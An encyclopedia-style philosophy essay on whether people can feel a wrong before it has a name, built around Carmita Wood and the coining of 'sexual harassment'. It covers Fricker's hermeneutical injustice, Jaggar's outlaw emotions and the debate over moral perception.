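# Feeling a wrong before there is a word for it: emotion, moral perception and learning values from reactions

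## What does it mean to feel a wrong before it has a name?

People sometimes feel that someone is wronging them before they can say what the wrong is, and occasionally before anyone in their society can. The standard example is sexual harassment, which existed long before the phrase came into use in 1975. Philosophers disagree about what such a feeling is and how far people should trust it. Some think of it as a kind of perception, some as a reaction that depends on concepts the person already has, and some as the raw material from which people make moral concepts. The subject draws on the philosophy of emotion, on feminist theory and on moral epistemology, the study of how people know right from wrong.

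### Carmita Wood at Cornell

In 1966 Carmita Wood took a job in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University. Five years later she became its first female administrative assistant, a promotion that brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor. Clanchy (2023), in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*, reconstructs what followed from histories by Susan Brownmiller and Fred Strebeigh. The professor would brush against Wood's breasts while reaching for papers, or stand where she could see him and jiggle his hand in his pocket in a sexually suggestive way. By 1974 she was under severe stress and had chronic arm pain that several doctors had failed to relieve. She applied for a transfer to another department, did not get it, and resigned.

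When Wood claimed unemployment benefits, an official of the New York Department of Labor asked why she had left her job. Wood was, in Brownmiller's words, "at a loss to describe the hateful episodes", and said only that her reasons were personal. The department turned her down. A press release from the following spring, *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné, 1975), gives a slightly different account. In this version it was the state that called her reasons "personal" and "non-compelling", in a ruling that also covered the physical effects of prolonged tension. So at some stage she had probably told the officials much more than that her reasons were personal, and they still did not accept it as a reason.

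Wood took her story to Lin Farley, a former journalist who taught a course on women and work at Cornell. Baker (2005) reports in *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* that Farley's students had talked about their own jobs the previous autumn, because little had been written on the subject. Every one of them had quit or lost a job at least once because men's behaviour had made her too uncomfortable. Karen Sauvigné, one of Farley's colleagues, remembered Wood's arrival as "one of those click, aha! moments", because all the women present had been through something similar and none had ever told anyone. They decided to hold a speak-out, a meeting at which women testify in public about their own experience. They needed a name for the problem to publicise the meeting, and someone suggested "sexual harassment". The speak-out drew 275 women on 4 May 1975, in pouring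 rain.

### Five conditions a person might be in

Wood's distress clearly came before the words. It is less clear what kind of state she was in during those years, and the possibilities differ in ways that matter for everything else in this subject. The transcript of Working Women United's *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975) is a good place to see them side by side. (It is better as illustration than as evidence. The main speakers had prepared for weeks with the organisers, and they were describing old feelings in a vocabulary they had just acquired.)

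A person may feel nothing, or almost nothing, before a wrong has a name. Connie Korbel, who had worked with Wood, had shrugged off men's passes for years. She could not remember ever having had a job without sexual harassment, but until she heard Farley speak that afternoon, she said, "I didn't realize it."

Or a person may feel bare distress, which is feeling bad in a situation without any sense that someone is at fault. At eighteen, Louisa served beer in a delicatessen where drunken students jeered at her and spilled things to make her clean up. She recalled thinking at the time only that the job made her "uptight" and that she would quit. The pain in Wood's arm, considered alone, belongs here too. Chronic pain is a sign that something is bad for the person who has it, and for all Wood's doctors knew, the cause might have been typing.

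Felt wrongness is different because it is directed at an act. It is a feeling, such as resentment or indignation, that the act is not all right, whether or not the person can say why. Susan Madar, a former switchboard operator whose supervisor used to follow her into a closet and pinch her, reported "a confused anger". She felt insulted and degraded but also flattered, and underneath she half believed that she deserved no better. She could not have defended her anger, but it was still directed at what her supervisor did.

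Kate Harps fits none of these neatly. She was a secretary whose boss began to find fault with everything she did after she stopped going out with him. She said she buried the incidents because she thought the problem was her own inability to cope. Several other speakers also described blaming themselves, so we shouldn't assume that people who feel something is wrong will blame the right person.

Someone can also have a private concept, which lets her think of the episodes as being of one kind without a word that others would recognise. Lou Edelman worked in a corporate mail room where her boss kept putting his hands on her. She drew an imaginary line around herself and told him that anything inside it was hers. Later she told the personnel office that "something's going on that shouldn't be going on". She had a rule that covered every instance and had judged them wrong, but she had no name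 for them. Someone can also group such episodes without condemning them. Korbel classed men's passes together as "that game", and for years the term implied no complaint.

The public label, a word or phrase that people can use with each other, comes last, and it reaches some people before others. Bartlett (2022), in *Children and Marginalization*, points out that the concept of sexual harassment took years to spread, so for a long time many victims did not have it. People can also learn a label before they grasp the concept. Denise Rush, a union representative, told the speak-out that the men at her factory spent their shift yelling "That's sexual harassment!" at one another and laughing on the day activists leafleted there.

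The best guess is that Wood's condition in 1974 was felt wrongness, perhaps with the beginnings of a private concept. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, who made the case famous, holds that the experience was barely intelligible even to Wood. Clanchy notes that several critics find this hard to reconcile with Wood's decision to ask a feminist group for help, since a woman with no idea that anything sexist had happened to her would hardly have done that. The critics seem right about that much. But Wood also said at the speak-out that she had thought she was alone until it all started, which suggests she lacked the idea of a kind of thing that happens to women at work. We can't be sure, because all her recorded statements date from after the meetings with Farley's group.

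### Harm, wrong and the parts of a feeling

Moral philosophers distinguish a harm, which is a setback to someone's interests, from a wrong, which is treatment that a person has a claim against. A flood harms people without wronging them, and someone who secretly reads a friend's diary may wrong the friend without doing any harm. Wood's arm pain was a harm, but the professor's conduct would still have been a wrong even if she had stayed well.

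Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Grief, fear and resentment all have negative valence, and a bad enough headache can be as unpleasant as any of them. Valence alone therefore cannot separate bare distress from felt wrongness. The difference is in how a person experiences what the feeling is about. Someone who fears a thing experiences it as dangerous, while someone who resents an act experiences it as a wrong.

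This is also why an emotion can be right or mistaken. An emotion is fitting when its object has the feature the emotion presents it as having. Fear of a rabid dog is fitting, for example, but fear of a harmless spider is not. Harps's self-blame was intense and sincere, but it was not fitting because she was not at fault. It would have been fitting for her to resent her boss.

Thin moral concepts, such as "wrong" and "bad", only evaluate, while thick ones, such as "cruel", also describe. To call an act cruel is to condemn it and to say something about what it was like. "Sexual harassment" is a thick concept. According to Gender Equalities at 50's *Sexual harassment*, a University of Edinburgh page, Farley defined it in 1978 as uninvited and unreciprocated conduct by men which "asserts a woman's sex role over her function as a worker". Everyone in Ithaca in 1974 had the concept of wrong, but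 nobody had the concept of sexual harassment available to them. When people say that Wood felt a wrong before she had the concept for it, they nearly always mean the thick concept, and forgetting this causes a good deal of confusion.

### What was missing

Fricker (2006), in *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation*, called what happened in the benefits office hermeneutical injustice ("hermeneutical" means relating to interpretation). On her 2007 definition, people suffer this injustice when hermeneutical marginalisation leaves an important part of their social experience "obscured from collective understanding". A group is hermeneutically marginalised when its members have a smaller part than others, or none, in the activities through which a society works out how to interpret things, such as making law. The marginalisation makes the case an injustice. A person with a disease that medicine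 has not yet identified may be just as unable to explain herself, but she is merely unlucky if nobody kept people like her out of medicine.

The definition leaves open who fails to understand. In *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, Goetze (2018) separates a cognitive harm, where the person cannot make sense of her own experience, from a communicative one, where she can but the people she needs to convince cannot. Fricker's example of the communicative harm is the hero of Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, who knows that his stalker is dangerous but cannot get the police to see it. Goetze also stresses that a marginalised group may have worked out concepts that the wider society lacks. A wrong can therefore have no name in the benefits office while people elsewhere in town understand it well, as was the case with Wood's by April 1975.

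The official already had a concept to apply, "personal". Nemy's *Women Begin to Speak Out Against Sexual Harassment at Work*, published in the *New York Times* in August 1975, reported Farley's testimony that most male superiors treated the matter as a joke. Defendants in the first lawsuits spoke of bad manners. Falbo (2022), in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, argues that concepts like these can do damage by themselves, by crowding out a better one that is already available. Her main example is Brock Turner, a Stanford student athlete accused of rape, whose image as a "golden boy" made it harder to see him as a rapist, although the concept of a rapist had been in common use for decades. If Falbo is right, coining a name is not always enough, and a feeling that something is wrong may have to compete with an existing account on which nothing is wrong.

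Maitra (2018), in *New Words for Old Wrongs*, argues that new labels of this sort, at least at first, let people see an experience as a novel instance of something whose moral character they already know. The word "harassment" already existed in 1975, and people already knew that harassing someone is bad. Wood made the same kind of connection in the press release when she said that pinching, leering and the rest were "as intolerable as poor lighting, safety hazards or insufficient ventilation". She was classing the professor's conduct as a bad working condition, which any union member in the state would have understood.

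An unnamed wrong here means a kind of wrong for which a society has neither a label nor a shared concept. People facing one may still be able to think about it using the thin concept of wrong, neighbouring thick concepts and comparisons. This makes Wood's case less mysterious, but also weaker support for the more ambitious claim that feelings can detect wrongs without any help from concepts, because her feelings very likely had such help.

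Maitra adds that the borrowed familiarity has a drawback, since the new labels also distort the experiences they pick out. A possible example comes from the speak-out, where Madar complained mainly about employers who ignored her, or gave her less work, because they did not find her attractive. She called this sexual harassment too, with some justification, given its source. But "harassment" suggests unwanted attention, and her problem was mostly a lack of attention.

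### Three meanings of "before"

The claim that feeling comes before the concept can mean at least three things, and people often present evidence for one as evidence for another.

The plainest sense of "before" is *earlier in time*. Wood was ill by 1974 and the label dates from 1975, so her distress came before the label. It is harder to show from dates that her distress came before every private concept she had.

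"Before" can also mean *more basic in explanation*. On this reading, people have the concept of a wrong because they can feel resentment and indignation, and an account of the concept has to mention those feelings. A feeling can come first in time without being more basic in this sense. A smoke alarm may go off before anyone sees the fire, yet the fire explains the alarm. Similarly, Wood may have felt resentment years before she had the concept of sexual harassment, and felt it only because she already had some idea of the respect an employee can expect.

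The remaining sense is *able to serve as evidence without the concept*. This is the claim that a feeling can give someone reason to believe an act is wrong even though she cannot say what kind of wrong it is. The philosopher Alison Jaggar made an influential case for something like this. The claim does not follow from either of the other two senses. Harps's self-blame, for example, came early enough but was very weak evidence about her own failings.

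In the evidential sense, what a feeling shows can also depend on whether other people share it. Each of the women who met in Ithaca had some reason to put her discomfort down to bad luck or her own temperament. Once they compared notes, that explanation became much harder to believe, because it required every woman in the room to have the same private problem. Their feelings were no stronger than before, but together they were evidence of a pattern, which the women could see before they had settled on what to call it.

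This matters for value learners, AI systems that infer what people value from data about them instead of receiving a fixed goal. Such systems learn mostly from what people can say, such as which of two answers is better or which principles they accept. In 1974, a record of what Wood told the benefits office might have contained little more than the word "personal", but the pain in her arm, her transfer request and her resignation were all available to anyone who thought to connect them.

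## What are outlaw emotions, and what did Jaggar claim for them?

Carmita Wood's distress is evidence about the professor's conduct only if people can learn about the world from their feelings, and philosophers have often doubted that they can. In *Love and Knowledge*, Jaggar (1989) argued that they can, and that some of the most informative feelings are ones a society regards as out of place. She called these outlaw emotions. She offered the paper as a preliminary sketch without conclusive proofs, and some steps in its argument are much better supported than others.

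### Against the Dumb View

Jaggar first needed an account of emotion that allowed it to be informative. She opposed what the philosopher Elizabeth Spelman had named the Dumb View, that an emotion is just a bodily sensation such as a pang, a flush or a tremor. A pang isn't about anything, so if anger were only a pang, it might distract people or spur them on, but it could never be right or wrong about what had happened to them.

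Jaggar objects that the same sensation can go with different emotions, that people can be angry without realising it, and that someone can be outraged by an event for years, even at moments when she is calm. She supports the first objection with an experiment by Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer, in which people injected with adrenaline took their excitement for different emotions depending on their circumstances. These objections aren't decisive, because a defender of the Dumb View could say, for instance, that lasting outrage is just a tendency to have angry pangs. Jaggar's more important point is that emotions have objects. The same restlessness is anxiety if a mother is thinking about her daughter's lateness, and anticipation if she is thinking about tonight's performance.

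By the 1980s many philosophers had accepted this and treated an emotion as a sensation plus a judgment. Jaggar thought they had brought back the old split between feeling and thought, now inside the emotion. If the feeling is only a sensation, we can ask whether the judgment is true, but not whether the feeling is appropriate to the situation. She says a good theory has to avoid this problem, though she does not work one out. She also does not count mere sensations, such as hunger pangs, as emotions. On her account, the pain in Wood's arm was not an emotion, although a dread of going to work would have been.

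Jaggar also argues that emotions are socially constructed. Adults teach children what to fear and how to show grief. Societies also differ over what an emotion is. English speakers describe anger as a hot fluid that may burst out of a person, whereas the Ilongot of the Philippines apparently think of it as something between people, for which one of them may receive payment. Jaggar's deeper argument is that emotions involve judgments, judgments require concepts, and people get their concepts from a society. Nobody could feel betrayed, for example, in a society without norms of fidelity. So a society's concepts and language limit what its members can feel, which creates a problem later in the paper.

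Finally, she holds that emotions are partly active. The psychologist James Averill reported that students who recorded their anger for two weeks came to see it as more controllable and more useful than they had assumed. One found that her anger worked less well as a defence once she noticed what it was for. Jaggar suggests thinking of emotions as habits, which people can break with more or less difficulty. People can't just decide what to feel, but they can re-educate their feelings over time.

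### The dispassionate investigator

In the view of science that Jaggar calls positivist, emotion may suggest a hypothesis but must play no part in testing it. Researchers repeat one another's work, and if they all get the same result, the first investigator's feelings presumably did not produce it. Jaggar replies that repetition removes only the biases that differ between investigators, not the attitudes they all share. Her example is nineteenth-century anthropology, where contempt for people of colour shaped what counted as a fact and was so widespread that hardly anyone remarked on it.

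This is a good argument, but it supports recruiting investigators with different feelings better than it supports Jaggar's stronger claim that dispassionate inquiry is a myth. In a note, she considers whether the ideal of dispassionate inquiry might still reduce bias in a more equal society, even if nobody ever lived up to it. She doubts it would, mainly because she thinks the ideal disguises the politics of science.

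Jaggar also objects that the ideal harms subordinate groups, including women, because Western culture has associated them with emotion and dominant groups with reason. She sees no reason to believe that emotion influences women's thinking more than men's, and suggests that women merely have more permission to show it. Anger is an exception, since men may show it, and Spelman observed that this adds to their authority. The more forcefully a woman protests, the more emotional she seems, and the easier it becomes to discount what she says.

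### Feelings a society does not prescribe

Jaggar thinks that people absorb their society's values as they learn its words for emotions, and that in an unequal society those values tend to suit the people at the top. She expects most people, women included, to feel some contempt for women. Gut responses seem natural to those who have them, so they make existing social arrangements look natural too. If this were all that feelings did, the positivists would be right to keep them out of inquiry.

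But the control is incomplete, and people sometimes feel resentment instead of gratitude for welfare payments and hand-me-downs, or revulsion at socially approved ways of treating children or animals. Jaggar calls these outlaw emotions, which are "distinguished by their incompatibility with the dominant perceptions and values". The people who feel them are often those most harmed by the status quo. A person of colour who hears a racist joke is more likely to be angry than amused, and women subjected to men's sexual banter are more likely to be uncomfortable or afraid than flattered. A person can also feel the outlaw emotion and the expected one together, as the switchboard operator Susan Madar did when she felt both insulted and flattered.

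The definition does not require an outlaw emotion to be right. Silva (2021), in *The Epistemic Role of Outlaw Emotions*, points out that the term also seems to cover feelings that conflict with egalitarian values, so a bigot's resentment would count in a society that had really accepted equality. Outlaw emotions can be mistaken under oppression as well. In one of Silva's examples, a female academic is proud of having aggressively shut down a junior colleague in public. Her pride is an outlaw emotion because convention condemns such conduct in a woman, but she has done nothing to be proud of.

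It also matters whose values the emotion conflicts with. Silva describes outlaw emotions as conflicting with much of what the person herself believes, whereas an ordinary recalcitrant emotion, such as fear of a dog believed harmless, need conflict with only one belief. Jaggar defines outlaw emotions only by their conflict with society's dominant values. By this definition, a convinced feminist's anger at a sexist joke is an outlaw emotion, although it agrees with everything the feminist believes. Jaggar's own example of a recalcitrant emotion is nearly the opposite case, a feminist who still craves men's approval. The hard cases are those in which a person's emotion conflicts with both society's values and her own beliefs.

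### Alone and in company

A person who is alone in having such a feeling may be unable to name it, and Jaggar says she may come to doubt her own sanity. Her paper suggests that this is because people treat fear as reasonable when they can identify a danger, and as irrational or pathological when they can't. If a woman is frightened by sexual innuendo in a society that regards it as harmless fun, she can't point to a recognised danger. By the standards she shares with everyone around her, the fault must be hers, and words such as "prudery" and "paranoia" are already available to describe it.

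People who share an outlaw emotion have the basis for what Jaggar calls a subculture, with perceptions and norms that oppose the prevailing ones. Comparing experiences gave the women in Ithaca evidence of a pattern. Members of a subculture can also treat discomfort as the normal response to innuendo, so that a lack of discomfort is what needs explaining. Sharing an outlaw emotion makes it easier to take seriously, but people can also reassure one another that a baseless fear is justified. A group therefore still needs some way to find out whether its emotion is right.

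Marilyn Frye had described what other people contribute in more detail in her 1983 essay "A Note on Anger". Whitney recounts Frye's example of someone who walks off with another person's hammer in *Anger Gaslighting and Affective Injustice*. When the owner angrily demands it back, she implies that her project is worthwhile and that the hammer rightly belongs to it. Frye sees anger as a claim to a domain and as a social act that needs what she calls uptake, much as a bet needs someone to accept it. Other people have to let the anger direct their attention to what it is about. Frye observed that women's anger often gets no uptake because listeners try to calm the woman down and discuss her "mental stability" instead.

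Frye thought this made anger useful for finding out one's position. Rodriguez (2021) explains that Frye compared it to cartography, because a woman can map other people's ideas of what she is by noticing where, with whom and about what she can get angry and get a hearing. If people respond respectfully to her anger about her child's school but not to her anger about her own pay, she learns something about how they see her.

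Whitney adds that a lasting refusal of uptake can damage the anger itself. She quotes Gloria Steinem, who said she could eventually tell people on a Thursday that she had been angry on a Monday, but not at the time. Others feel sad where they might have felt angry, or become less sure of themselves when they are angry. If Whitney is right, the absence of anger is poor evidence that nothing is wrong, because the people who ignore a woman's complaints may also have taught her not to feel angry.

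The best-known statement of anger's value is *The Uses of Anger* (Lorde, 1981), a speech by the poet Audre Lorde to the National Women's Studies Association. Lorde called anger "loaded with information and energy". She described speaking angrily at an academic conference, where a white woman asked her to say how she felt, but less harshly, or the woman would be unable to hear her. Lorde suspected that the woman felt threatened by the message rather than the manner. She also distinguished anger between peers, which aims at change, from hatred, which aims at destruction.

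Lorde already had a concept for the wrong that angered her, though she is sometimes grouped with Jaggar. She began her speech by defining racism, and she could say exactly what she objected to, including the association's refusal to waive the conference fee for poor women and women of colour who wanted to present. Her speech better supports the claim that anger can inform the people who hear it.

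### Two jobs for an outlaw emotion

Jaggar claims that outlaw emotions help knowledge grow in two ways. The more obvious is by motivating inquiry. Someone can remain shocked by a situation for years, and her shock may lead her to investigate it and affect which problems she chooses to study. A positivist could accept this, since the feeling only starts the investigation.

Jaggar's other claim is bolder. Outlaw emotions may let people perceive what accepted descriptions conceal, and may give the first sign that the descriptions are wrong. A person feels a puzzling irritability, revulsion, anger or fear, and only on reflection becomes conscious of what she was already aware of at "gut level", which is that she is in a situation of coercion, cruelty, injustice or danger. Here the feeling is itself a kind of awareness. Silva matches the two roles with two positions in recent philosophy. In one,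 emotions push people to look for reasons, and the reasons do the justifying. In the other, an emotion gives some support to a belief directly, as the look of a red ball supports the belief that it is red. (Silva goes on to argue that neither position can explain how outlaw emotions justify beliefs.)

In 1986, Marilyn Friedman described a case that shows why the bolder role might be needed. She was writing about autonomy, roughly the ability to live by one's own values. Harry Frankfurt had proposed that people are free when their will matches what they want, on reflection, to will. Droege explains in *Life as an Adjunct* that Friedman objected to giving priority to what people want on reflection.

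Friedman imagines a housewife whose upbringing has taught her that a woman's place is in the home. She is persistently dissatisfied and repeatedly feels the urge to flee the responsibilities and limits of her domestic life. The natural way for her to check whether the maxim is true is to test it against her highest principles, but those include ideas about proper sex roles, duties to others and self-sacrifice as a feminine ideal. She learned these along with the maxim, so they will probably support it. If she follows Frankfurt's advice, she will side with her principles and treat the urge to leave as a temptation. Friedman concludes that her frustration, grief and depression, and the resulting wish to change her life, "may be her only reliable guides".

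Friedman proposed that people should check their desires and principles against each other, with neither having final authority. Droege notes that hierarchical theories like Frankfurt's may be less strict than this criticism assumes, and cites John Christman's defence of them. Still, the case seems to show that when someone's principles all come from the same doubtful source, any correction has to start somewhere else, and her feelings are an obvious candidate.

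The case doesn't show that the feelings will lead to the right correction. A person can feel frustration, grief and depression without seeing any act as wrong, so the housewife may feel only distress. Her misery might come from the maxim, but also from this particular marriage or from an illness. Droege, by comparison, had decided after much reflection to teach philosophy as an adjunct, a marginal post without benefits, so that she could also care for her family. She still endorsed both commitments but often felt rotten. She concluded that the fault lay largely in how society organises work and family, and that she could keep her values. Lasting unhappiness gave each woman a reason to re-examine her situation, but it was not enough to show whether she should revise her principles.

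### Which outlaw emotions to trust

Jaggar asks why anyone should trust the emotions of subordinated people. She counts an emotion as appropriate if it is typical of a society in which all human beings, and perhaps other living things, flourish, or if it helps to bring about such a society. Joy in using one's creative powers is therefore appropriate, and so is anger when someone denies people that chance. Presumably there would be less to be angry about in such a society, so anger must qualify mainly because it helps to create one.

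Jaggar admits that her test is "extremely vague" and may be nearly tautologous. People who disagree about whether something is unjust will usually disagree about whether it lets everyone thrive. The test also measures something different from fittingness, which is what matters to anyone who wants to use feelings as evidence of wrongs. An exaggerated rage at a fairly harmless official would pass the test if it helped to bring about a better society, even though the official had done little to deserve it.

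To make the test usable, Jaggar relies on a claim she had defended in a 1983 book, that reality looks less partial and distorted from the standpoint of the subordinated. She argues that subordinated people have easier access to this standpoint, so their emotions are more likely to be appropriate than those of the dominant class. Her support from science includes Jane Goodall's empathy with chimpanzees and the geneticist Barbara McClintock's affection for the maize plants she studied. These examples suggest that caring about a subject can make someone a better observer of it, but they provide very little evidence about whether subordinated people's feelings are generally more reliable.

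The white women Lorde addressed in her speech were subordinated as women, but they met Black women's anger with fear and guilt, which she thought mostly protected their ignorance. A rule that favours the feelings of the subordinated does not settle what to do when a person is subordinated in one respect and dominant in another. Jaggar says in the same paper that class, race and gender shape everyone's emotions, but her test does not account for people in this mixed position.

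Friedrich (2024), in *The Bellwether of Oppression*, goes further and denies that anger reveals injustice by itself. Friedrich argues that anger is at bottom a response to having one's aims thwarted, as when a vending machine keeps one's money. It shows that a person cannot go on as before, but not whether the world or the person should change. Privileged people also get angry when they lose advantages they should never have had. For Friedrich, anger reveals an injustice only once someone interprets it using at least a minimal theory of society, and working out that interpretation is a political achievement.

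Jaggar could accept much of this. She says that emotions can be self-deceptive, inaccurate or shaped by oppressive values, and that nobody should trust women's feelings without question. Her stated conclusion is only that people should take discordant emotions seriously instead of ignoring or suppressing them, and she makes a good case for it. The further claim that some groups' emotions are more reliable than others' depends almost entirely on standpoint theory.

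### Does the feeling or the theory come first?

There is a tension in Jaggar's view that she only partly resolves. She says that emotions require concepts, and that outlaw emotions presuppose at least the beginnings of a critical perspective on society. But she also says that some of them are necessary for developing such a perspective, and that they may come before any conscious recognition that something is wrong. If a woman needs the perspective to have the emotion, and the emotion to get the perspective, it is hard to see how she could ever acquire either. (Naomi Scheman had already asked whether a woman's anger exists before she names it.)

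Jaggar's answer is a feedback loop in which feelings prompt new observations, the observations go into a theory, and the theory changes what people feel. She describes it as an upward spiral in which neither feeling nor reason is more basic. A woman who learns that her university systematically pays women less than men may feel differently about her past and present treatment there, and then start asking new questions. Friedrich retells a case from the writer bell hooks, who felt a murderous rage at a white man beside her on a plane. His casually racist behaviour did not seem enough to explain it. The rage made her start writing, and she used her understanding of racism to trace it to the racist incidents, that day and throughout her life, that had built up to it.

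But hooks already had a theory of racism, so her case doesn't show how the loop starts. More helpfully, Jaggar says in a note that people who would deny being feminists can still be angry when someone is mistreated just because she is a woman, and she calls such emotions "prefeminist". These emotions require some idea of mistreatment, which nearly everyone has, but not a theory of patriarchy. If outlaw emotions generally begin like this, much of the tension disappears, because the concepts needed to have them are more ordinary than the ones they help people develop. Wood's resentment, if that is what she felt, needed only the concept of a wrong.

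One problem for this reading is Friedrich's argument that if anger only responds to norms a person already holds, she can learn nothing new about injustice from it. That conclusion seems too strong. Someone who knows a language well can hear that a sentence is wrong before she works out which rule it breaks. In the same way, a woman who already believes that employees deserve respect might discover from her own anger that her boss's compliments are disrespectful. But the comparison assumes that her anger detects something about the compliments, rather than coming from a bad mood or an old grudge. Jaggar's loop describes how such awareness can grow once people have it, but doesn't explain how a feeling could be awareness of a wrong in the first place.

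## Can someone perceive that an act is wrong without having the concept?

Jaggar thought a person could be aware of cruelty or injustice at gut level before she consciously recognised it. One way to explain this is that she perceives it, much as she might notice that a colleague is angry before giving it any thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* points out that if people do perceive right and wrong, moral inquiry starts from experience rather than abstract reflection. The usual examples in this debate are bystanders watching something dreadful that they could easily describe. It is less obvious what the theories imply for someone like Carmita Wood, who was the target and lacked a word for what was happening.

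### Harman's burning cat

Much of the debate goes back to an example in Harman's *Ethics and Observation* (1977). Someone rounds a corner and sees children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. Harman says this person does not need to work out that the act is wrong, because anyone can see that it is. Defenders of moral perception often use the example, but Harman used it to question whether such seeing is evidence of anything except the observer's own moral outlook.

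Harman compares a passer-by who sees children set fire to a cat and thinks they are doing wrong with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The physicist's thought is evidence of a proton because the best explanation of why she had it includes a proton that caused the trail. Harman argues that we can explain the passer-by's thought by mentioning the cat, the fire and the passer-by's moral sensibility, without needing any fact about wrongness.

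Nicholas Sturgeon replied that the wrongness does make a difference. According to Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), he thinks the act is wrong because it is gratuitously cruel, so if it had not been wrong, it would not have been cruel either. The children might have been petting the cat, and then nobody would have thought they were doing wrong. Philosophers still disagree about this, and *Making Moral Judgments on Adequate Grounds* (2025) offers another account on which observation is connected to moral facts. But whether a perception of wrongness can justify a belief is a separate question from what concepts a person needs to have that perception.

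Harman thought that to observe something is to form a belief as a fairly direct result of perceiving it, and that nobody can form a belief without the concepts it involves. Even to see children burning a cat, a person has to know something about childhood, animals and fire. To see that the act is wrong, she also needs the concept of wrong. His example is therefore not a case of perception without concepts, although people sometimes use it as one.

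On Harman's account, Wood could still have made a moral observation. She had the thin concept of wrong, so she could have watched the professor and immediately thought, "That's wrong". But she could not have observed that his behaviour was sexual harassment, just as someone who had never heard of protons could not have looked at the vapour trail and seen that a proton was going by.

### Seeing a wrong and seeing its wrongness

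Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, gives a much fuller theory. He starts by distinguishing seeing a wrongful deed from seeing its wrongness, which people tend to confuse. A dog watching a stabbing sees a wrongful deed but doesn't see its wrongness, just as someone can see a beautiful painting without seeing its beauty.

To explain what more a person can see, Audi relies on the idea that a wrong act is always wrong because of its other features, such as being a lie or breaking a promise. He calls these features the act's base properties, and people can often see or hear them in the ordinary way. On his theory, people see the wrongness *by* seeing the base properties, just as they see a tree by seeing the colour and shape of its foliage. The wrongness itself does not have to affect anyone's eyes. When Audi recognises a friend at the airport, he sees her even though it is her colouring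 and shape that affect his eyes.

But the dog sees the stabbing too, so seeing base properties cannot be enough. Audi adds a felt response, which may be disapproval or revulsion but need not be emotional. In one of his examples, someone gives unequal shares of medical supplies to boys and girls who have the same infectious disease, and an observer may sense a "felt unfittingness" between this act and the situation.

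Jonathan Dancy objected that adding outrage to the sight of a stabbing does not seem to produce a perception with moral content. Audi replied that the feeling is integrated with what the observer sees rather than added to it. On his view, someone who sees an unjust distribution senses the injustice as connected with the unequal shares and is disposed to believe that the distribution is wrong because of them. This reply is reasonable but rather vague. It clearly excludes someone who watches a stabbing while feeling sick for an unrelated reason, but it is much less clear how closely a feeling must be connected to a sight for the two to form one perception.

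### How much language does Audi require?

Audi says that perceiving an injustice need not be tied to the word "injustice" or any synonym, and he leaves open how far it depends on language at all. He supports this by distinguishing ways of seeing one thing *as* another. A very young child may see an approaching dog as dangerous, and back away, without any idea that danger means possible harm. An adult who sees a hard handshake as intimidating needs the concept of intimidation, but she doesn't have to put it into words. Audi holds that the simplest moral perceptions require only the child's kind of seeing.

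Audi thinks this may be how children first acquire moral concepts. A toddler who sees a babysitter slap a sibling might be upset in a different way than when the sibling cries just as hard over a stubbed toe. Audi says that when and how children acquire the concepts this way is an empirical question.

He also leaves open the question that matters most here, whether a person needs any moral concepts to be capable of moral perception. He denies only that she must apply them every time. If she needs none, a creature with no moral ideas could sense an injustice. A more modest claim, which could hold even if she needs some, is that a person with ordinary moral ideas could sense a wrong that none of them quite fits. That is much easier to believe, and it is enough for Wood's case, because she presumably knew what an insult was.

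On Audi's theory, Wood could have perceived more than "this is not all right". The unfittingness she felt would have been connected with particular things she saw and felt, such as where the professor's hand was and how long it stayed there, so it would have felt different from being pressed against a stranger in a crowded lift. But she could have perceived all this about the act without recognizing what *kind* of act it was. The theory doesn't imply that she would have sensed a connection between the professor's reaching for papers and his jiggling his hand in his pocket, or between either of these and a waitress across town quitting her job.

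Another difficulty is that much of what makes conduct harassment is not visible. A professor might brush against a woman's breasts once by accident, but an accident is harder to believe the tenth time, and his power over her job also matters. Audi can say that background knowledge helps people to see such things. On his account, someone who watches a man slash a car's tyres may see the wrong partly because she already knows whose car it is. Similarly, a woman who remembers the professor brushing against her last week may sense a wrong when he does it again today. But then her perception depends on having already connected the two episodes, which is a large part of what she would need the concept for.

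Audi allows that people can fail to notice a wrong as they watch it. In another of his examples, a domineering man shakes hands with a smaller man of lower social status and squeezes until the other's hand turns red. An onlooker may see all of this and realise only later that it was intimidation.

### Perception or a trained response?

Väyrynen (2017) objects in *Doubts about Moral Perception* that people can have all these experiences without perceiving anything moral. He argues against the claim that moral properties can be part of the content of perceptual experience, where the content is roughly what has to be true for the experience to be accurate. He notes that Audi endorses only the weaker claim that people perceive moral properties by perceiving their base properties. Väyrynen is willing to grant that people can perceive complicated things, such as that a tree is a pine. He also agrees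 that moral feelings usually blend with what people see into one fairly seamless experience.

He then imagines two people watching the children burn the cat. Norma is revolted, and the act immediately strikes her as bad. Alex shares her moral outlook but has a disorder that prevents him from feeling empathy, so he has to work out that the act is bad from the cat's behaviour and the norms he has learned. Their experiences obviously feel different. A defender of moral perception would say they differ because badness appears in Norma's perceptual experience but not in Alex's.

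Väyrynen uses the example of Marie, a trained physicist, to argue that this does not follow. When Marie sees a vapour trail, she is immediately convinced that a proton has just passed. She is reliable about this and doesn't have to reason it out. Still, there is no good reason to say that protons appear in her visual experience, because it is at least as plausible that she is making a habitual judgment based on her training. Norma may likewise be using her background moral beliefs to classify what she sees, too quickly to notice.

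Väyrynen argues that this explanation is also simpler. A photograph of a child living on the street, a verbal report of abuse and an imagined hit-and-run can all strike people as bad in much the same way. A single capacity for making such transitions explains all of these responses, but a perceptual capacity would explain only the ones that begin with perception. He also points to how people check their reactions. Someone who suspects an optical illusion looks more closely or gets a ruler, while someone who doubts a moral reaction usually tries to imagine the situation from another perspective or to think of something they have overlooked. This last argument is weaker, because a woman who is not sure whether a man's hand on her shoulder was friendly may well try to imagine his perspective and also watch carefully what he does next time.

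In a 2015 paper, Audi answers earlier versions of the objection, which Väyrynen had put to him in commentaries in 2009 and 2014. Audi agrees that background beliefs can affect what people experience, but denies that they must serve as premises. Someone may need to know a culture's conventions to hear an insult, yet hear it without inferring it from those conventions. People process a lot of information without drawing inferences, as when they recognise a face. A person can even have all the premises for a conclusion and reach it without using them.

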